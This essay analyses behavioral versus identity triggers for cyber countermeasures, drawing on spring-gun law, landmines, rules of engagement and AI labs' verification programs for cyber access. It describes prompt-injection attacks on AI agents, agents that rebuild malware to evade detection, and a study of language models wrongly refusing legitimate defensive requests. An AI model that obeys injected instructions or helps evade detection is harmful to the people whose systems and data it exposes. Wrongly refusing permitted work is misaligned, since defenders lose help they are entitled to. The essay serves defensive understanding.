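# Countermeasures triggered by a target's behavior rather than its identity

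## What a behavioral trigger is

A behavioral trigger is a rule in computer defense that releases a countermeasure when a system does a certain thing, regardless of who owns the system. For example, a website may refuse further logins after ten wrong passwords, and a bank's software may freeze a card after purchases in two distant cities within an hour. The same kind of rule could also govern harsher tools that wipe, disable or lock out another party's computer. Such a tool works as well on a friend's machine as on an enemy's, so someone has to choose its targets. One proposed remedy is to release it only when a system does something hostile. It is an open question whether this solves the targeting problem or shifts it to defining hostile behavior, detecting it, tracing it to the right machine and deciding who may change the definition.

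### Tools that work on any target

A capability is *target-agnostic* if it works equally well on any target, friendly or hostile. One example is the disk-wiping command that administrators run on old laptops before selling them. It takes the name of a drive and overwrites that drive with zeros, whoever owns the data.

Most destructive capabilities in computing have this property because friends and enemies buy the same processors, run the same operating systems and rent space from the same cloud companies. A method that breaks one side's machines will usually break the other's. Attackers and defenders also use many of the same operations. Ransomware, which extortionists use to scramble a victim's files, relies on the same kind of encryption that protects the files on a lost phone. Defenders routinely delete intruders' backdoors, but attackers do it too. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking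 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that investigators found an attacker's script that erased webshells (small scripts through which an intruder sends commands to a server) installed by rival attackers.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, make the point about AI in general, calling advanced AI systems "generally agnostic to offensive or defensive orientations", with some exceptions. They observe that pattern-recognition software can detect anomalies on a network or help to build attacks that evade detection. They attribute the orientation to how people develop, deploy and control the technology. A disk wiper fits that account well, because it will spare friends only if someone builds restraints around it.

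### Trigger and effect

A countermeasure is an action that a defender takes against a system, and it has two parts. The *trigger* is the condition that the defender must observe before releasing the effect. The *effect* is what the countermeasure does to whoever receives it, from a few seconds' delay to the destruction of a machine. A designer can choose the two separately, so a burst of suspicious requests, a match on a blocklist or an officer's order could each trigger either a delay or a wipe. Target-agnosticism is a property of the effect, so any ability to tell friend from foe must come from the trigger or from limits on how far the effect can reach.

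A *behavioral trigger* depends on what the defender has observed a system do. An *identity trigger* depends on who or what the system is, regardless of what it is doing. Blocklists of internet addresses are identity triggers, and so are classic antivirus signatures, which identify a known malicious file by its contents before it runs. A pure identity trigger must produce the same result for a client before and after it goes from reading a single file to copying ten thousand. If a thief's client and a police client leave identical records of their actions, a purely behavioral trigger must fire for both or for neither.

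In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes joining a behavioral trigger to an automatic effect. Nouri wants AI "that can fight back" by learning what normal activity looks like, flagging departures from it, and containing or neutralizing the threat before anyone notices. Banks already use models of this type to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would put similar models in power grids, to catch odd voltage flows before they damage equipment, and in DNA-synthesis laboratories, to halt production when an order contains toxin genes. Nouri doesn't specify how far "neutralize" may go, while others openly call for letting defenders strike back at an attacker's own machines. A model trained this way detects unusual activity, which is only a proxy for hostile activity.

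Defenders have long used simpler devices that respond to behavior. A *tripwire* is a marked boundary that raises an alarm or starts a response when crossed. A *honeypot* is a decoy system, file or credential with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Researchers have recently tried such decoys on AI attackers. A *rate limit* caps how many actions a client may take in a given time. A *circuit breaker* stops all activity of a given kind when a measured quantity passes a threshold, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall in prices. Rate limits and circuit breakers have a built-in effect, which is to refuse the next request or stop everything for a while, whereas tripwires and honeypots only signal when to act, so the defender can choose the effect.

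### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, takes actions as well as writing text. The program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses an action, such as running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result, then the model chooses again. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack in which agents "monitored, evaluated, acted and re-planned in real time". Sysdig, a cloud-security company, contrasted ordinary attack software, which follows a script, with the AI agent behind the first such intrusion it recorded, which chose its steps as it went, without a prepared playbook.

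An agent's owner may know little about the details of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in data thefts the AI company investigated, the operators often set a general goal, such as using a stolen credential, and left the agent to make sense of an unfamiliar network.

An agent can also act against its owner's will. One cause is *prompt injection*, text that an AI model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a model receives both its owner's orders and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an agent asked to summarize a folder of invoices may send the whole folder to an outside address if one invoice contains a line telling it to. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who planted instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment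 for automated tests, and obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several AI companies' models. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure then used similar techniques to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

### The records server and its four clients

Suppose an AI system guards a server that holds an organization's confidential records. The guard watches every client, meaning every program that connects to ask for records. If it suspects a client, it can slow the client down, divert it to a copy of the server stocked with invented records, or wipe the machine it connects from.

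One night, four clients each present a valid access key, try several folders that the key does not open, and then request hundreds of records a minute in numerical order.

One of them is an intruder's AI agent, which a thief has sent to copy the records.

Another belongs to a security tester whom the organization has hired to break in and report the weaknesses. Testers resemble intruders because the two often use the same tools. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar AI frameworks for penetration testing, as these authorized break-ins are called. The ransomware attacker in the Unit 42 case directed an agent to leave behind an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, much like the report a tester would deliver. Sometimes the same person does both. An attacker in Anthropic's case files claimed to have collected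 bug bounties, the rewards companies offer for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had infiltrated and extorted.

Another agent is run by a partner firm to reconcile its files with the organization's. The partner means no harm and has the right to connect, but its agent has read a document containing injected instructions and is now following them.

An attacker has forged the remaining requests using the address and access key of a bystander, who has sent nothing, so any retaliation will hit the bystander. Stolen keys already cause this kind of confusion. Anthropic points out that a thief who uses someone else's AI key gains cover as well as free computing, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys through a proxy (an intermediary server) so that the traffic blended in with the owners'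 own.

A simple behavioral trigger for the guard is a client requesting more than two hundred consecutive records in a minute. All four clients set it off. If the effect is a delay, the tester loses an evening and the partner's files are late, but both can bear that. Diversion does more damage, since the tester will write a report about a fake server and the partner may copy invented records into its real books. A wipe erases the tester's laptop, the partner's working system and the computer of a bystander who never connected. It may also miss the thief, who could well be using somebody else's machine.

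### Why the question is practical in 2026

AI agents now do much of the work of an intrusion, and they do it quickly. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly thirty targets and a handful of successful break-ins. By November 2026 the human role had shrunk further. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers an operation that, Otto reports, Google's analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage. The system compares widely used software before and after each security patch, infers which flaw the patch repairs, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

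Attack times have fallen to hours and in some cases minutes. On November 28, 2025, attackers who used language models for reconnaissance, writing code and widening their permissions took full administrative control of a company's Amazon cloud environment in under ten minutes, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026). *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) gives the time as eight minutes. The agent that Sysdig observed copied an internal database less than an hour after gaining its first foothold, and the copying took less than two minutes. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. The attack that Unit 42 investigated took less than ten hours, while the investigators would have expected human teams to need around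 two weeks.

These cases are striking ones. Anthropic says so of its own and adds that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Broader figures are consistent with them, though. Cybersecurity Dive, citing data from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites IBM research that found attackers using AI in one in four breaches over the past year. In the same research, the mean time to identify and contain a breach was 247 days. Faster countermeasures don't help against a breach that nobody has noticed, so a good deal depends on the trigger detecting it.

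Defenders are automating in response. Unit 42 recommends playbooks that simultaneously revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze software build pipelines and isolate cloud accounts, without waiting for a person. It also recommends setting strict rate limits on AI services and watching for the patterns that agents leave, such as bursts of requests, many parallel logins and rapid switching between refused and accepted attempts. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes a defensive system that runs on the company's Gemini models. Recognizing known malware is becoming less useful. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's files had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did.

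Most of these automated effects are far milder than a wipe, and a defender can reverse many of them. But automating them removes a human check that used to protect those targeted by mistake. An analyst with a day to investigate could call the partner firm or ask colleagues whether anyone had hired a security tester. When an intruder needs only eight minutes to take control, there may be no time to call, so the trigger's conditions must already cover whatever the analyst would have learned.

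## The argument that a behavioral trigger solves the targeting problem

A defender can use a behavioral trigger without knowing who the attacker is. A blocklist can't stop an attacker whose address nobody has recorded, but a countermeasure that responds only to attacks seems to avoid this problem. It could be able to wipe any computer in the world and still never wipe a friend's, because friends don't attack.

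Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The countermeasure releases its effect only when a system meets the trigger condition.
2. Only hostile behavior meets the condition.
3. The system that suffers the effect is the one that behaved that way.
4. The effect stops at that system.
5. Nobody can change the condition without authority.

Therefore, the countermeasure harms only hostile systems.

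The conclusion follows if all five premises hold. Premises 1 to 4 cover a single firing. Premise 5 ensures that they stay true in later firings, since anyone who could secretly rewrite the condition could turn the tool on whomever they liked. The conclusion doesn't establish that the countermeasure will hit the thief, or that its effect is a fitting response to what the hostile system did.

### The relocation objection

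The relocation objection is that a behavioral trigger shifts the work of choosing a target but does not eliminate it. An officer who picks a machine to wipe has to establish that its user is an enemy, the address is correct, no one else depends on the machine, and the order came from someone entitled to give it. With a behavioral trigger, nobody does this work at the moment of firing, but someone still has to do it. Deciding who is an enemy becomes deciding which acts are hostile (premise 2), and finding the right machine becomes tracing an act to its source (premise 3). Avoiding harm to others depends on how far the effect can spread (premise 4), and control over orders becomes control over the trigger condition (premise 5).

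In the records server example, premise 2 is false for the security tester, because the organization had authorized the requests that set off the trigger. Premise 3 is false for the bystander, who sent nothing. If the partner firm's computer also holds another company's payroll, wiping it makes premise 4 false. Premise 5 fails if an intruder gets into the guard's settings and lowers the threshold from two hundred records a minute to two, so that the organization's own staff set off the trigger.

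All five premises also have to hold at once. If each held in 95 of every 100 firings and the failures were independent, at least one premise would be false in about 23 of every 100 firings (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

Moving the burden can still reduce it, because a committee can define hostile behavior months ahead, test the definition on old logs and debate the hard cases, which an officer deciding during an incident cannot do. The proposal therefore survives the objection, but as five separate claims that each need evidence.

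### Spring guns

Weapons that fire on behavior are much older than computers. A spring gun is a loaded firearm rigged to fire when someone treads on a wire or opens a door. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, compared such devices with a human guard. A guard can recognize a lawful visitor, choose how much force an intrusion calls for, and shout a warning first, whereas a spring gun fires the same shot without warning at whoever sets it off.

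The defendant in *Bird v. Holbrook*, an English case of 1828, grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20 or more, he set a spring gun there and ran its wires across several paths, about fifteen inches off the ground. He gave no warning. The plaintiff went in to fetch a stray peafowl, touched a wire and was shot.

The court held that the plaintiff could recover damages. Justice Burrough said that the owner could not even have taken the plaintiff into custody if he had been present, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best relied mainly on the lack of notice. He thought it showed that the owner had set the gun to injure trespassers, since a hidden gun cannot deter anyone. According to *Loomis v. Terry*, a later judgment about a fierce dog, Best held that humanity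 requires the fullest possible notice.

Premise 2 fails here. The trigger condition was pressure on a wire, and a man chasing a peafowl presses a wire just as a tulip thief does. Premise 3 held without any effort by the owner, because whoever moved the wire was standing in front of the gun. A defender on a computer network has no such assurance, because requests can be forged.

Bohlen and Burns cite a 1923 Virginia decision about a storekeeper who had attached a spring gun to his door. The gun killed a policeman who was trying the door, as a burglar might also do, and the court upheld the storekeeper's conviction for second-degree murder.

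The law excuses a person on the spot who honestly and reasonably mistakes a harmless visitor for a dangerous burglar. In *State v. Green*, a South Carolina case of 1921, the court refused to extend this excuse to the owner of a spring gun, even where the visitor's conduct would have misled a reasonable owner. Bohlen and Burns thought the ruling sound. They explain that the law requires the person who shoots to actually believe in the danger, and that someone at the scene may notice the truth despite suspicious appearances. The analyst who once had a day to telephone the partner firm protected innocent clients in the same way.

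*Katko v. Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971) is a harder test, because this time the trigger caught a real thief. Meyerowitz (2019) retells the case in *Landmarks* with security robots in mind. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. They boarded up the windows and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and wired it to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. They put up no sign warning of the gun. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. He later said he had done it "because I was mad and tired of being tormented".

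A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. He spent forty days in the hospital. Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys.

Chief Justice Moore framed the issue as whether an owner may protect personal property in an unoccupied house with a gun that can kill. The court held that the owner may not, because the law places human safety above property rights. Katko kept his award of $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap anywhere if it can seriously injure the person who triggers it.

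Premise 2 also fails in this case, since a firefighter or a lost child could have opened the same door. But the only person the gun hit was a thief, so the argument's conclusion held that night, and the Brineys still lost. The court's reason, which none of the five premises covers, was that stealing jars is a hostile act but doesn't justify a shotgun blast. To justify the countermeasure, the argument therefore needs a further premise that the hostile act is serious enough to warrant the effect. A client that tries one locked folder may be hostile, but wiping its owner's computer would be a grossly disproportionate response.

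### Landmines

*Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls these mines "victim" actuated. Most weapons need someone to aim and fire them, but a mine goes off when a person steps on it, handles it or disturbs a wire attached to it.

In December 1997, 121 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will disable, injure or kill at least one person. This definition depends on the trigger, so a soldier who watches a path and sets off an identical charge by hand is not using an anti-personnel mine in the treaty's sense. The countries that joined could still use explosives, but they gave up charges designed to be set off by the victim.

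Premise 2 fails because the condition is just being there, which a child playing football meets as readily as a soldier on patrol. Premise 4 can fail too, since fragments from some mines hit people who never touched the wire. Premise 5 holds, but unhelpfully, because once an army has moved on, nobody can change the condition, with or without authority. In 1998, mines from the Second World War were still occasionally killing people. Some newer "smart" mines destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, but the treaty bans those as well, and until that time they fire on the same condition as any other mine.

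A supporter of behavioral triggers can reply that these devices are crude because a wire or a pressure plate registers only a single fact, while software guarding a server can examine every request a client makes. This is a fair point, and mines show that a narrower trigger helps. According to the ICRC guide, 0.5 to 50 kilograms of pressure detonates an anti-personnel mine, while an anti-vehicle mine normally requires 100 to 300. A child can therefore usually walk over an anti-vehicle mine unharmed, but a family driving to market can still set one off, and the guide describes these mines as a serious threat on roads that civilians use. The ban nevertheless does not cover them or naval mines, according to *Are landmines illegal* by the demining organization FSD.

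Anti-handling devices, which are attachments that set off a mine when someone tries to tamper with it or otherwise deliberately disturbs it, come even closer to a trigger for hostile acts. The Ottawa Convention allows them on anti-vehicle mines. A passing child is unlikely to set one off, but the ICRC calls them a particular danger to soldiers and deminers. A deminer clearing ground handles a mine much as an enemy engineer would. The Virginia policeman and the security tester were in a similar position. Better sensors can protect people who wander in by accident, but they offer less protection to people whose jobs require them to act as attackers do.

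### Added triggers and built-in triggers

The wire on Edward Briney's shotgun was an *added* trigger, meaning a restriction attached to a weapon that works just as well without it. He could have unfastened the gun from the bed and fired it at anyone. A *built-in* trigger is part of what causes the effect. Suppose the guard leaves a decoy password in a file, and the password opens only a sealed-off account full of invented records. A thief who uses it wastes hours and reveals which file the password came from. The guard cannot do this to someone who never uses the password.

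A trigger is built in when the countermeasure's holder cannot produce the effect on any system that has not met the condition. The guard's wiping tool fails this test because a programmer could delete the two-hundred-record rule and still have a working wiper. The decoy password passes, since it is only a line of text in a file until someone uses it.

By that standard, only a built-in trigger changes the capability. If the trigger is just a policy about when the holder will use a wiper, the wiper is still target-agnostic. A thief who copies it, or a new manager who inherits it, gets the full capability and may drop the policy.

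A built-in trigger doesn't make a weapon discriminating, however. An ordinary mine has a built-in pressure fuse, and a footstep sets it off. The holder can also still pick the victims by choosing where to put the device. An army can lay mines on the path to a village, and a malicious administrator could email the decoy password to the partner firm with a note calling it the new login. The password is fairly safe in ordinary use because few people have an innocent reason to try it and trying it does little damage.

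In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a case about spring guns, English judges applied the argument that anyone caught by a built-in trigger has done the harm to themselves. *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut judgment, recounts that the plaintiff had been gathering nuts in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten guns, and that he knew about them. He lost, and Justice Holroyd held that, given the warning, firing the gun was the trespasser's own act. The decision drew strong protest, and in 1827 Parliament made it a misdemeanor to set spring guns with intent to kill or gravely injure, except at night to protect a dwelling house.

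Bohlen and Burns rejected Holroyd's reasoning because a trespasser who knows about the guns takes a risk, hoping to miss the wires, but does not agree to be shot. They were much more tolerant of barbed wire, although it also injures the innocent and the guilty alike, because the injury is slight, people can usually see or expect the fence, and owners often have no other practical way to protect their land. For the same reasons, a decoy password is easier to defend than a wipe, whoever triggers it.

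### Whether a tamper-resistant policy is enough

The best reply in favor of added triggers is that a policy can be as good as a built-in limit if nobody can get around it. A bank vault's door could open at any hour, but a time lock stops the manager from opening it before nine, even at gunpoint. A designer could similarly restrain the wiper by encrypting its destructive part and giving the key to a separate organization, which would release the key only on evidence that a client had met the condition. The partner firm cares whether the guard will wipe its computer, and such a lock could determine that as firmly as a change in the weapon could.

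Some built-in triggers can also be removed. Someone with the right skills can take the fuse out of a mine and reuse the explosive in another weapon. Many added triggers may differ from built-in ones only in how hard they are to remove, and good engineering can make them harder to remove. The decoy password is an exception, because removing its trigger leaves nothing to reuse.

This seems right, within limits. It answers the complaint that an added trigger is only a promise, provided that the lock covers every copy of the weapon. Software is easy to copy, and a thief with a single unencrypted copy of the wiper could delete the rule and keep the rest. A strong lock also slows down an owner who discovers that the condition is wrong and needs to correct it.

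Even a perfect lock would establish only premise 5, that nobody can change the condition without authority. If the Brineys had sealed their gun and its wire in steel, it would still have fired when Katko opened the door. A guard with a rule against rapid copying that nobody could alter would still wipe the security tester's laptop.

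## Where behavior and identity cannot be separated

The guard's rule against rapid copying catches the security tester as well as the thief, and describing the copying in more detail would not distinguish them. The guard would need to know who the client is and what the organization has allowed it to do, which a behavioral trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Authorization

Port scans and exploits raise the same difficulty, because an intruder and a hired tester can send identical traffic. A port scan tries to connect to a computer's numbered ports to find out what services the computer is running. Intruders scan to find a way in, and testers scan to find it first. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, and running one is an attack or a legitimate test depending on who does it.

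Authorization allows a particular person to do certain things to a particular system, usually for a limited time. A tester may have permission to attack the records server this week, but not the payroll server, and not next month. Anti-hacking laws and AI companies' terms for users both depend on authorization. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a ban on compromising computer systems "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Someone who sees only the commands often can't tell whether any of these conditions applies.

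The tester could tell the guard about the contract, but a thief could make the same claim. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested how language models treat such claims. They used 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in a national competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization (for example, by saying the student was on the defending team) and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded these requests to remove the mention of authorization, the refusal rate for them fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

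The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But any model that receives only text has the same problem, because a liar can type a claim of permission as easily as an honest user can. Useful evidence of permission has to come from a source that a thief cannot easily imitate.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI took on this problem on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability, and launched a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the flaws or exploit them.

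The process begins by classifying behavior. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model sorts them into categories. Low-risk dual use covers educational and other legitimate work that someone could misuse. High-risk dual use covers activities such as complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. The most serious category, harmful actions, includes stealing credentials or data from third-party systems. Even this category depends partly on identity, because whether a system belongs to a third party depends on who is making the request.

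OpenAI reroutes high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this can affect legitimate developers and security professionals, and says they can regain access by verifying their identity. Willison (2026) describes the check as a photo of a government-issued ID, which an outside company processes. A verified user could then send the same request and get an answer from the stronger model. Verified users who frequently sought help with harmful actions could still lose access.

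OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the AI responses that the second model flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. OpenAI accepted these false positives to catch more dangerous requests. Vaughan (2026) lists public complaints up to July, including one that called OpenAI's coding app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work.

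On April 14 OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for users willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that risk depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic was relying even more heavily on identity at the time, limiting its Mythos Preview model to certain organizations regardless of what other users planned to ask. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organizations had access.

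OpenAI's program is now part of Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported the arrival of two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, verify their identity, pay for an eligible plan, turn on extra account security and register a physical security key. Existing individual members had until October 1 to meet the security requirements. OpenAI reserves Red for approved businesses, with occasional exceptions. It relaxes the safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red users. A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

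Without the physical key, a thief who took over a verified account would inherit its privileges. Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again. Verified users also remain subject to the behavioral trigger, and a request may still be refused if it looks offensive or is too ambiguous.

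### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic makes a similar exception for security professionals who use its Claude models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on October 6, replaces a single level of access with three. The table compares these levels with OpenAI's tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
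| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

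AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning. Anthropic approved the researcher about three hours later under an earlier version of its program. The work was no safer than before, but Anthropic now knew who was doing it.

Both companies use identity as a stand-in for authorization. A passport shows who a tester is, but not whose server they may attack. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring in-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI tells its members to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. A verified tester could still break either company's rules by using a model to attack someone else's server without permission, which is one reason to keep monitoring people after approving them.

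### Conduct and status in the rules of engagement

Armed forces must also decide whether to act on what people do or on who they are. The US Standing Rules of Engagement, a 2005 directive on when the military may use force, provide for both (Department of Defense, 2023, redacted copy).

Under the conduct rule, a unit may defend itself against a *hostile act* or *hostile intent*. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. The status rule applies once an appropriate authority has declared a force hostile. The basis for engagement then "shifts from conduct to status" (Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School, *Operational Law Handbook*, 2020), and US forces may attack members of that force without first observing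 a hostile act or hostile intent.

A soldier who fires because of a driver's conduct doesn't need to know the driver's name or allegiance, but must judge whether the driver is attacking or about to attack. The soldier should also give a warning if there is time, use no more force than a decisive response requires, and stop when the hostile conduct stops. Critics think the hostile-intent rule leaves too much to the individual soldier's judgment, and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) faults it for "excessive subjectivity".

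A soldier who targets someone for their status can skip most of those judgments. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes a training example in which an unarmed enemy soldier only stares, and the correct response is to shoot. The soldier who fires must still correctly identify the person as a member of the hostile force, but someone more senior has already decided that the force is hostile.

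The law of armed conflict makes a similar distinction between status and behavior. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that soldiers may attack some people at any time because of their status, but may attack civilians only while they are directly taking part in hostilities.

In practice, each rule considers both identity and behavior. Under the status rule, a soldier may not shoot a member of a hostile force who is surrendering or who is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness. The conduct rule depends on identity because a shot is a hostile act only if it threatens certain people or property. Before firing on an aircraft in self-defense, US forces should also consider whether it is a civilian plane, whether a defector is flying it, whether the crew is lost or in distress, and whether hijackers have taken control. The same flight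 path could be an attack or a plea for help. A hijacked airliner resembles the partner firm's agent, since in both cases the owner means no harm but someone else is in control.

### Groups, blocklists and malware

Many triggers combine past behavior with present identity. When an authority declares an armed group hostile because of its attacks, it is responding to behavior, but a soldier who later fires on a member is responding to identity, since the member may have joined yesterday and never attacked anyone. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) offers a partial safeguard by explaining that labels such as "terrorist" don't settle whether a person is a lawful target, and that the decision must rest on the person's function and conduct at the time.

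A blocklist built from past attacks works in much the same way. An address goes on the list because of behavior, namely an attack made from it, but the guard then checks only identity, by comparing each client's address with the list. If the internet provider gives a listed address to a new customer, the guard will block that customer for the previous customer's attack.

OpenAI's account enforcement shows how a record of behavior can gradually turn into a status. The company counts strikes against each account and may suspend or ban the account in serious cases. A ban blocks even harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and said in its guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex that it planned to move most checks to individual requests. It also lets companies that build products on its models label each end user, so that OpenAI can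 act against one without cutting off the others. Expiry dates for addresses on blocklists would also help, because old behavior is weaker evidence about whoever holds an address now.

Malware is the hardest of these cases to classify. An antivirus signature is an identity trigger, but it matches file contents, which largely determine what the program does. A signature therefore predicts behavior better than an address does, because an address can pass to a new user.

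Predicting a file's behavior from its signature can still fail in both directions. An attacker can rebuild the malware so that it does the same damage with different contents, as the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's files did. A researcher may keep an exact copy in a sealed laboratory, where it harms nobody. If the file is a penetration-testing tool, its signature matches both the tester's copy and the thief's, so a match doesn't show whether the user has permission.

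### Behavior as a first filter

When behavior alone cannot determine the target, it can still narrow the set of possible targets. Suppose ten thousand clients connect to the records server in a night and twelve of them copy records at high speed. The guard needs to check permission for only those twelve. OpenAI's original program had a similar design. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, and only those who frequently did high-risk work had to verify their identity. Checking only the smaller group spares most people an intrusive check and leaves the defender far fewer cases to investigate.

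The filter has removed every client who looks harmless, so the remaining twelve are thieves and the innocent people whose work most resembles theft. The second check therefore has to deal with the hardest cases.

A list of approved tests would protect the security tester but not the partner firm, whose permission covers only its own files. The guard would correctly conclude that the firm's agent had exceeded its authority, even though the firm meant no harm. In the bystander's case, the guard would detect an unauthorized client using the bystander's key and attribute that client's actions to the bystander. The list would also help the thief, who could steal the tester's credentials and copy records undisturbed until the test was over.

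A defender can rely on behavior alone when it is willing to refuse an act to everyone. Anthropic prohibits certain uses of Claude in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data or devices. Some people have permission to destroy data on a large scale, such as an administrator retiring many old servers. Anthropic can still refuse the administrator, who loses little and can use an ordinary disk-wiping command instead. If the guard instead wiped the computer making the request, the administrator would lose a working machine.

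## Rate limits and circuit breakers

Rate limits and circuit breakers count requests and act when there are too many. They treat every client alike, so the defender does not need to know which clients are honest or whether any request is hostile.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use an algorithm called the *token bucket*. Each client has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the guard refuses requests from a client whose bucket is empty. In any period of *t* seconds, a client can therefore make at most *b* + *rt* successful requests. The refill rate *r* limits the client's long-run average request rate, and the capacity *b* limits the size of a burst.

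Suppose the guard gives each client of the records server a bucket of 60 tokens that refills at one token a second. A clerk who opens 20 records in ten seconds still has about 50 tokens left, and the bucket is full again ten seconds later, so the clerk never notices the limit.

The thief's agent requests 600 records a minute, or ten a second. Its bucket loses ten tokens and gains one each second, so the bucket is empty in just under seven seconds. After that, only one request in ten succeeds. The agent gets 120 records in the first minute instead of 600. Copying 100,000 records now takes nearly 28 hours instead of less than three.

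The security tester and the partner firm's agent work at the same speed, so they slow down just as much. If the guard counts requests by access key, the forged requests use up the bystander's tokens, and the guard will turn away most of the bystander's own requests that night. Counting by internet address would cause other mistakes, because everyone in an office may share one address. Even a rate limit must therefore attribute each request to someone, although an error does little harm.

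A thief who knows the limit can request one record a second and finish in the same 28 hours without being refused. With ten stolen keys, the thief gets ten buckets and can again take 600 records a minute. The guard could add a combined limit for all clients, but the thief could then use up the shared allowance and leave none for the clerk.

### Williamson's virus throttle

A limit works better if it counts something that attackers do much more often than other people. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed such a count for worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson's throttle therefore limits only connections to new machines.

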